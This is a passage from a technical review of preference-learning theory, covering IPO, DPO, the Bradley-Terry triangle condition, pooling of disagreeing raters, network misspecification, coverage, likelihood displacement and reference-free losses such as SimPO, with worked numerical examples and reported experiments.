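This is the usual objective with g as the reward, so the best policy is π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β)/Z. Write ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and h(y,y′) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). At the optimum,

h(y,y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) )/β.

One could train a policy by shrinking the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody knows g. IPO puts a single vote in its place: I is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ wins, and the loss is the average of (h(y,y′) − I/β)². This looks wrong, because the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, which differs from g(y) − g(y′). It works because y and y′ are independent draws from μ and h splits into a term for each. Since g averages ½,

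E[h·I] = E[h·(g(y) − g(y′))] = E[ℓ(y)(2g(y) − 1)],

so the two squared losses differ only by a constant. Each comparison enters in both orders, once with I = 1 and once with I = 0. Adding the two squares and dropping constants leaves

L(π) = E[ ( h(y₊,y₋) − 1/(2β) )² ].

DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a target gap and rises beyond it. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous raters, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. In the test with three responses, IPO's optimal policy at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

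In exchange, IPO gives up the link between the policy and people's reward. Take the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 from earlier sections. If they appear equally often in the comparisons, their win rates g are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. If the response with reward 0 makes up 90 per cent of the draws and the others 5 per cent each, the gaps between successive win rates become 0.23 and 0.16, even though the rewards are still evenly spaced. The trained policy therefore depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. DPO's optimum would be the same in both cases. Because g never exceeds 1, IPO can also multiply the odds of one response against another by at most e^(1/β), however much better the first response is.

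### The triangle condition

Suppose now that nobody is unanimous, and let f(y,y′) be the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model requires f(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′), so for any three responses

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁) = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The converse also holds, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show. If the sum is zero around every triangle, pick any response y₀ and define r(y) = f(y,y₀). The triangle formed by y, y′ and y₀ then gives f(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′). This is Good's condition from 1955, written in logarithms.

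A cycle of majorities breaks the condition, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too. The following numbers come from an example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026).

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 59.9% | 0.4 |
| B and C | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| A and C | 59.9% | 0.4 |

The majority preference in every pair fits the order A, B, C. But the first two rows imply log-odds of 2.4 for A over C, which would mean that 91.7 per cent of people prefer A to C, and only 59.9 per cent do. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

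*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can predict which response the majority prefers if the majority's preferences form a consistent order. Such a reward exists here, but RLHF and DPO also use the sizes of the majorities, so they need a reward that predicts those too.

### An error that larger models keep

Wills and colleagues measured how badly a set of preferences breaks the condition. Their triangle-curl, I, is the average squared sum around a triangle whose three corners are independent draws from the compared responses. They then bounded the excess loss, the amount by which DPO's average loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. For the best available reward, the excess loss is at most

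(network error) + I/24,

where the network error measures how well the network can represent the best score. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²I/6.

The 24 has a simple origin. The average squared distance between f and the nearest difference of scores is I/3, and an error of e in the log-odds costs at most e²/8. A deeper and wider network drives the network error towards zero, but I depends only on people's preferences and on which responses they compare. (Networks too limited to represent a reward that does exist are a separate problem.)

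In the triangle above, if the three responses are equally likely, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. Otherwise the sum is zero, so I = 2/9 × 2.0² = 0.89. The upper bound is then 0.037 and the lower bound, with δ = 0.119, is 0.002. The best reward's actual excess loss is 0.028. The lower bound is loose, but it is positive, so no network can remove the error. Neither bound applies to unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite.

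*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that a richer model can do worse. It splits the excess loss into a part from responses that the model's features can't tell apart and a part from preferences that no reward can fit. Richer features shrink the first part and can enlarge the second. This tradeoff seems less important than it sounds, because a model with finer features can always copy the coarser reward, so the lowest possible total can't rise. In the paper's own example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The best reward is the same for all three responses whether or not the features can distinguish A from C, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each pair. Better features only move the loss from the first part to the second. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate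 number of features, but that probably reflects the fitting procedure.

### What the fit recovers

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not the triangle condition holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting it yields the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

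For the triangle above, weighting the three pairs equally gives rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit ranks B above A, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and a majority also prefer A to C. If the data contain five times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.26. If the preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model and there were plenty of data, these frequencies would make no difference to the fitted rewards.

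Pukdee and colleagues also found a way of collecting data that makes the Bradley-Terry model fit perfectly. If the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋, the model holds exactly with reward log(p₊/p₋). A developer can meet this condition by taking all the winners from a good model and all the losers from a bad one. The reward then describes the two models, and nobody has to judge any responses. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people have such a reward in mind.

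### Raters who miss things

Xing's triangle arises from raters who know what they want but don't always notice it. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in reward multiplied by the rater's attention to that pair, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer shown. Attention has the same role as k, the coefficient of rationality, but varies between pairs. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no such habits. Attention of 0.4 to A and B, 2 to B and C, and 0.2 to A and C gives exactly the log-odds in the table. Raters easily see that B is better than C but hardly notice how good A is, so the fit ranks A, the best response, second.

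The model is motivated by a "rationally inattentive" rater, who maximises the expected payoff of a choice minus κ times the information gathered. The solution has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with the rater's average rate of choosing each option as the reference policy and κ in place of β. Xing treats this as motivation for the formula above, but the formula doesn't follow from it in general.

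If attention is the same for every pair and there are no habits, attention only rescales the reward. If attention varies, an even split of votes between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that the difference is hard to see, as with a fluent answer that is subtly misleading. More votes can't determine which is true, because for any reward, some pattern of habits reproduces the same choice probabilities. Even when attention is known and habits are absent, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better.

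### Pooling raters who disagree

Even if attentive raters each follow the Bradley-Terry model, their combined preferences can violate it. Suppose 40 per cent of raters give A, B and C rewards of 8, 4 and 0, and the other 60 per cent give them 0, 1 and 2.

| Choice | First group (40%) | Second group (60%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98.2% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| B over C | 98.2% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
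| C over A | 0.03% | 88.1% | 52.9% |

The majorities form a cycle, though every rater has a consistent ranking. The first group is almost certain about neighbouring responses, so it can hardly be more certain about A and C. The second group has only weak preferences between neighbours but is fairly sure about A and C, and it outvotes the first group on that pair. When the three pairs are equally common, the best single reward separates A from C by only about 0.07, although each rater's own reward separates them by at least 2.

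The order of the fitted rewards follows from the condition on wins in the first section. If pairs are independent draws from μ, the best fit satisfies

Σ μ(y′) σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = g(y)

for every response y. The left side rises with r(y) and is otherwise the same for all responses, so the fit ranks them by their average win rate g. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its wins against all the others.

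DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. This casts doubt on a test by Azar and colleagues that used four responses and a uniform reference policy. DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99 per cent of the time and loses to each of the other two 75 per cent of the time, while IPO chose one that beats every rival 75 per cent of the time. When all pairs are equally common, both methods should make IPO's choice, so uneven data or unfinished training probably explains the difference.

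*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticises the Borda ranking with an example of five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats both other colours by 3 votes to 2, but red wins 7 pairwise votes in total and blue wins 6, so RLHF would favour red. The paper calls this counterintuitive. But two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so one could reasonably prefer red.

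### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the harm in terms of average utility. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with coefficient k. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. They proved that if each rater judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

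(k/2) (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.5 at k = 5. Suppose 20 per cent of raters give response a a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the rest give a 0 and all others 0.1. At k = 5, a wins 50.1 per cent of its comparisons, and a slightly smaller minority would make the split exactly even. The votes then say nothing about which response is a, yet its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08. The logistic function causes the loss, because it flattens out and so understates how much the minority cares.

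RLHF and DPO do worse than this minimum. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about k when k is large, and never more than the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 at k = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k. For example, suppose 3 per cent of raters have utilities of 0, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and the rest have 0.2, 0 and 1. At k = 5, a beats c 3.2 per cent of the time and b beats c 3.6 per cent of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the fitted reward puts b above a, although a would beat b 71 per cent of the time and has more than six times the average utility. This wrong ranking does no harm if the policy can produce c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and training shifts probability from a to b.

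Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does not fit a reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the minimum above. All these figures are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on comparisons between responses very different from those the reference policy produces. Nobody has shown that RLHF's distortion grows exponentially when the compared responses match the reference policy's.

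### The case for a single score

A false model can still predict well. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight data sets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. They rejected it on all eight. They then compared Elo, which keeps one Bradley-Terry score per player and updates it after each game, with methods that can represent cycles. On Chatbot Arena, Elo's average loss was 0.6607. Giving each model several scores led to 0.6611, and estimating a separate win rate for every pair led to 0.6619. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

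Tang and colleagues argue that Elo succeeds because most of the data are sparse and richer methods have more parameters to estimate. With many games per player, richer methods can outperform Elo, as they did on the card game Hearthstone. Chatbot Arena also had plenty of data, about 23,000 comparisons per model, so Elo's success there suggests that departures from Bradley-Terry are small. Xing's analysis of 15,001 Arena votes supports this. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone, and the best single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison.

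Both studies rank whole language models, using preferences averaged over many prompts and voters. A reward model scores individual responses to one prompt, where a few strongly divided groups could matter more. The triangle condition is also almost impossible to check there when each pair of responses has only one vote.

Sun and colleagues defend imperfect scores on different grounds, arguing that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. In more than 12,000 training runs, they found that ordinary classifiers, which don't assume the Bradley-Terry model, were a workable substitute. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several samples, but the KL-penalised optimum also depends on the gaps between rewards. Changing the rewards in the running example from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 4) preserves the order, but at β = 1 it raises the third response's probability from 0.53 to 0.89.

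## Limited networks and limited data, 2024 to 2026

DPO may not find the best policy even if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Its derivation assumes that a policy can match the closed-form optimum for every prompt and response separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Developers also have comparisons for only a tiny share of those responses.

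### What DPO fits when the network is too limited

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, published in October 2025, Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO learns in this situation. If none of the network's possible implicit rewards r̂ matches the true reward r, DPO with unlimited data picks the one that minimises

Σ n(x,y,y′) KL( σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) ‖ σ(r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′)) ),

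where n(x,y,y′) is the number of times people compared the pair, and the KL divergence is between the true and predicted chances of each vote. A similar formula appeared in the last section, for preferences that no reward can explain. Here a reward explains the preferences perfectly, but the network can't express it. In both cases the result depends on how often each pair was compared.

Their counterexample has three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter:

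π_θ = ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ) / ( e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1 ).

Training starts from θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. For any θ, the log-probability of response 3 is halfway between those of the other two, and so is its implicit reward. If u = βθ, the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 differ from that of response 3 by u and −u, respectively. The true differences are 1 and 2, which no value of u can match because u and −u cannot both be positive.

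If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and people prefer response 1 in 73.1 per cent of them, DPO sets u close to 1 to fit the data. That pushes response 2, the best one, below response 3. The table shows the result for β = 1 if people compare only responses 1 and 3.

| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
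| Starting policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| Best policy with one parameter | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |
| Closed-form optimum | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 2.58 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward. More votes on the same pairs or a better optimiser would not help, because the data are already unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry, and the loss is at its minimum. A different mix of pairs would help. If all three pairs are equally common, u is about −0.43, which is the right direction. The direction reverses once people compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other pairs.

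RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail in this way. It maximises average reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is zero for the starting policy. The best policy in the class must score at least as well on this objective as the starting policy, so its average reward can't be lower.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues then looked for a way to reach the RLHF solution without a reward model. When β is large, the best policy stays close to π_ref, and it depends on the reward only through the average of r(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) under the reference policy. Two rewards that differ by δ(x,y) therefore lead to the same policy if

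E_ref[ δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0.

Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data its own trainable number δ and minimises

−log σ( r̂(x,y₊) − r̂(x,y₋) + δ(x,y₊) − δ(x,y₋) ) + λ ‖ average of δ ∇log π_ref ‖²,

averaged over the comparisons. The δ terms absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, so that it no longer distorts θ. In the counterexample, the condition on δ reduces to δ₁ = δ₂. Setting u = −0.5, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1.5 and δ₃ = 0 reproduces every true difference in reward, so the mix of pairs no longer matters. At β = 1 the average reward is then 2.20. This is better than the starting policy but short of 2.42, because the theory is accurate only for large β.

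They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law and chemistry. The first column gives results after training on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and the second after training on other questions from the same test.

| Method | General preference data | Questions from the test |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
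| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all 12 comparisons of how well three models ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The tables don't include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO reaches the two-stage solution. The practical method also may not follow the theory closely. A large network has many more parameters than the data set has responses, so the gradients of those responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly on the data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit must then come from the penalty, which lets δ violate the condition slightly.

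### Responses missing from the data

A network flexible enough to express π* can still learn the wrong policy if the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed this problem in terms of coverage, assuming that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

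for every policy π, prompt and response. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, this requires π_ref to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. For the 24-token continuations that GPT-2 wrote in 2019, C would have to be at least 10^113. Local coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

They prove that DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose there are three responses and the reference policy never produces the third, so nobody judges it. Let β = 1, and suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for responses 1 and 2 that are each 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the loss is at its minimum. But the error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to response 3. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, even though DPO's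 derivation starts from a penalty on that divergence.

In a real model, π_ref would give response 3 a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability were 10^−40, the response would add about 8.5 nats to the divergence, and its implicit reward would be about 90. DPO's loss does not prevent this, because it involves only responses in the data.

Two-stage RLHF computes the penalty on responses that the policy itself generates, and developers usually keep the reward model's scores within some range. If all scores lie between −R and R, the closed-form optimum satisfies

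π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(2R/β).

With R = 5 and β = 1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so response 3 stays below 10^−35. The KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and Song and colleagues show that local coverage is then enough for RLHF. The limit loosens quickly as β falls. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same range of scores allows a factor of e^500, which rules out almost nothing.

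Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, assuming that the implicit reward is accurate on the compared responses. The one-parameter policy in the counterexample with rewards 2, 3 and 1 can't meet this assumption, so DPO fails there even though the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and C is only 3. Gopalan and colleagues add that DPO might never return the policy in the coverage counterexample. The proof shows only that such a policy would fit the data well.

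Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss and estimates it from the policy's own samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent and a divergence from the reference of 49 nats, compared with 44.4 per cent and 69 nats for DPO. PPO still had a higher win rate, so controlling the divergence doesn't explain all of the advantage of online training. Another remedy is a chi-squared penalty, which weights large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does.

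### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO's loss rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses, and in practice both often become less likely during training. Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to the choice of reference policy in their 2024 paper on tokens. Their argument uses an identity that follows directly from the definition of KL divergence:

E_ref[ β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β KL(π_ref‖π).

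The left side is the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference policy. It is zero when training begins and negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, as in the original DPO experiment on dialogue. If the preferred responses then have the same distribution as the reference policy's own, their average log-probability must fall. In the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it falls by 0.33 at the optimum.

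Song and colleagues object that both responses in a pair often come from the reference policy. In that case, the identity limits the average log-probability over preferred and rejected responses together, so the log-probability of preferred responses can rise. If people in the running example compare two different responses drawn from the reference policy, the log-probability of preferred responses at the optimum is 0.23 higher on average, and that of rejected responses is 0.57 lower.

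They also argue that a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be desirable. If the best response is missing from the data, its probability may have to grow at the expense of responses that are present. They simulated 100 responses described by 16 numerical features, with rewards that depended on the features and comparisons among only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online training made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely. They then removed the features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another. DPO still moved probability to the unseen responses, but it could not distinguish good ones from bad.

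Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the same fall, which they call likelihood displacement, occurs even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | Lowest | Other tokens that gained |
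|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can thus make it say "Yes". The reason is that tokens share parameters. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, and it computes the logit of each token z as the inner product of h with that token's own vector, w_z. To favour the preferred token over the rejected one, training moves h in the direction w₊ − w₋. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

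w_z · (w₊ − w₋).

For example, suppose that the vectors are single numbers, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Then w₊ − w₋ is 0.5, and each unit of movement raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 0.5 and 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most. (Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps the preferred token.)

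If every response had its own logit, a training step on a single comparison would change the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to 1 − π(y₊|x) + π(y₋|x). This quantity is never negative, so the step couldn't lower that log-probability.

The account of Razin and colleagues therefore needs no assumption about where the preferred responses came from, and it helps to predict which other responses will gain. It also predicts which comparisons cause the most trouble. For longer responses, they add up the vectors h at each position, giving H₊ for the preferred response and H₋ for the rejected one, and compute a similarity score:

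H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

They sorted two preference data sets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of preferred responses always fell more for groups with higher scores, and it rose for groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, was not informative.

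The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

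### When DPO and two-stage RLHF agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the two methods produce the same policy. The reward model must be able to express the same set of reward functions as the policy's implicit rewards. Every stage of training must reach its optimum, and the network must be able to represent the policy that best fits the comparisons. Both methods then find the same maximum-likelihood reward function, and reinforcement learning only converts it into a policy.

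The three-response counterexample shows why the first condition matters. RLHF does better than DPO there only because its reward model is more flexible than the one-parameter policy. If the reward model had the same limits as the policy, its scores would also have to be (u, −u, 0), up to a constant. Trained on comparisons of responses 1 and 3, it would learn u = 1, and RLHF would produce the same bad policy as DPO.

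Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that the extra stage can lose information about what people want but can't add any, because a reward model learns only from the comparisons and the policy's samples contain no new information about those preferences. Yet most empirical studies had found that online training worked better.

To find out why, they trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation data. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used DPO's loss, so any difference could not be due to the optimiser. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range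 of data sizes. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data.

Several explanations for the benefit of online training fit the evidence poorly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training could still improve the offline policy when all the comparisons came from one narrow source, so the benefit doesn't depend on giving the reward model more varied data. A difference in regularisation can't fully explain the benefit either, since both versions used the same regulariser.

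They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model scores only finished text, whereas a policy must account for how promising each unfinished text is, which depends both on the reward and on how the reference policy would continue. In the earlier token example, the policy had to learn an implicit reward of 0.496 for B, whose own reward was 0. On this view, a reward model can learn a simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO has to search among all policies.

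Three further results support this view:

- Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards from networks of the same size.
- Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries.
- The advantage of online training nearly vanished in two tasks designed to make writing no harder than judging. In one, the summaries had only two words, and online training added at most about 1 point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. Online training added nothing.

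For ROUGE-L, the two-word result seems unlikely to mean only that little was left to improve, since another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

### Later replies

In a 2025 paper on implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues challenged part of this explanation, the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to generate correct answers as well as recognise them. They proved that learning to recognise correct answers doesn't require learning to generate them. They also trained implicit reward models to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models learned to verify these routes accurately but could not produce them.

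This weakens the generation gap as an explanation for inaccurate implicit rewards, but it does little to support DPO as a way to train policies. Users need a model to generate correct answers, and a model whose log-ratios rank every answer correctly may still almost never generate a correct one.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ask which network is too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

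| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can express π* | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy network can't | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

In the last case, the two methods are equal if both networks can express the same rewards. The counterexample with rewards 2, 3 and 1 belongs in the lower left cell when RLHF has an accurate reward model. In that cell, DPO doesn't always catch up by collecting fresh human comparisons of the policy's own responses. Swamy and colleagues tested a different kind of online training, in which a reward model supplied the labels.

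Shi and colleagues think that the lower left cell is common in practice, because the policy has the harder function to learn. They also argue that DPO needs more data even when both networks are flexible enough. Suppose a response has two tokens and its reward depends on only k of d features. An implicit reward mixes the true reward with the value of what may follow, so it can depend on all d. They prove that, with n comparisons, a reward model can achieve a squared error of about k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, the DPO bound is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants.

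The proof is less relevant to practice than this suggests. The faster rate requires an estimator that directly limits the number of nonzero features, which is computationally hard. An efficient estimator has a proven error of about √(k log(d)/n), which is smaller than d/n only when n is below roughly d²/(k log d). But the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the efficient estimator. Standard reward-model training also doesn't explicitly search for sparse solutions.

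The experiments used GPT-2 Large, with a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. When the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last part of the reward model, DPO won. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models increasingly outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank. The results confirm that each kind of failure can occur, but they don't establish which is more common in large models, because the models tested were small and the researchers imposed the limits deliberately.

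## Other regularisers, 2023 to 2026

DPO's derivation relies on the KL penalty to give the optimal policy an exact formula, and to ensure that inverting this formula leaves only an unknown term that depends on the prompt alone, which cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. Several other penalties have both properties, and one of them doesn't need a reference policy.

### Plain entropy

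If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, the policy maximises E_π[r(x,y)] + α H(π). The first section derived the solution:

π*(y|x) = exp( r(x,y)/α ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp( r(x,y)/α ).

Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x). The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the loss for a trainable policy is

−log σ( α log π_θ(y₊|x) − α log π_θ(y₋|x) ).

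This is DPO's loss with a uniform reference policy, and also the loss of contrastive preference learning for one-step segments. With α = 1, the three responses in the running example get probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Under the KL penalty they get 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, because the reference policy favours response 1.

When the formula is applied to language, responses can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them. Unless their rewards fall without limit, Z(x) is infinite and no best policy exists. Capping the length makes Z(x) finite, but the earlier problem of gibberish remains. If there are 10^50 unreadable responses for every readable one and α = 1, the readable ones get more than half the probability only if their reward is at least 115 higher.

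### What SimPO takes from the derivation

In 2024, Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which trains on comparisons without a reference model. Its loss is

−log σ( (α/|y₊|) log π_θ(y₊|x) − (α/|y₋|) log π_θ(y₋|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed target margin. Without the lengths and the margin, this is the entropy loss above. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the simpler loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, built on this to connect SimPO to the same objective. They describe the length normalisation and the margin as practical additions that the derivation doesn't supply.

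Both additions change the policy that training aims for. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and no margin, length normalisation leads to

π(y|x) = exp( |y| ( r(x,y) − c(x) )/α ),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Under plain entropy, two equally good responses have the same probability. Under this formula they have the same average log-probability per token, so if a 10-token response has probability e^(−10), an equally good 20-token response has e^(−20). That suits language much better, since every extra token makes a text less probable. But dividing the entropy bonus by length doesn't quite lead to this policy. Differentiating the divided bonus leaves an extra α/|y| in the formula for the reward, which fails to cancel when the two responses differ in length.

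With the margin, the loss is no longer based on a probability. If two responses are equally good and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27 per cent chance of winning, so the chances add up to 54 per cent instead of 100. In the running example, ignoring length, the loss for responses 1 and 3 is smallest at a gap of 2.88 instead of 2, and the loss for each of the other two pairs is smallest at a gap of 1.65 instead of 1. No policy can minimise all three losses at once, because the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which would be 3.30.

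Çağatan and Akgün justify SimPO's margin γ as a stand-in for the reference model, since it takes the place of the term β log(π_ref(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) in DPO's loss. They tracked this log-ratio, averaged over each batch, while training a small model with DPO, and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. This is weak evidence that a constant can replace it, because batch averages vary less than single pairs. The margin may also have the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues found that two supervised models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only about 44 per cent of pairs, so the term that γ replaces was negative for most pairs.

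### Early comparisons with and without a reference

Liu and colleagues also tested the entropy loss without SimPO's additions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 64,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following that adjusts for response length. They used the best coefficient for each method.

| Training | Score | Average length of output | Coefficient |
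|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 7.57 | 205 | none |
| DPO | 16.25 | 359 | 0.01 |
| Entropy loss | 12.84 | 745 | 100 |

The entropy loss helped, but less than DPO, and the model trained with it produced outputs twice as long. The researchers traced the length to the end-of-text token. The model gave this token more extreme probabilities but distinguished less between good and bad places to stop.

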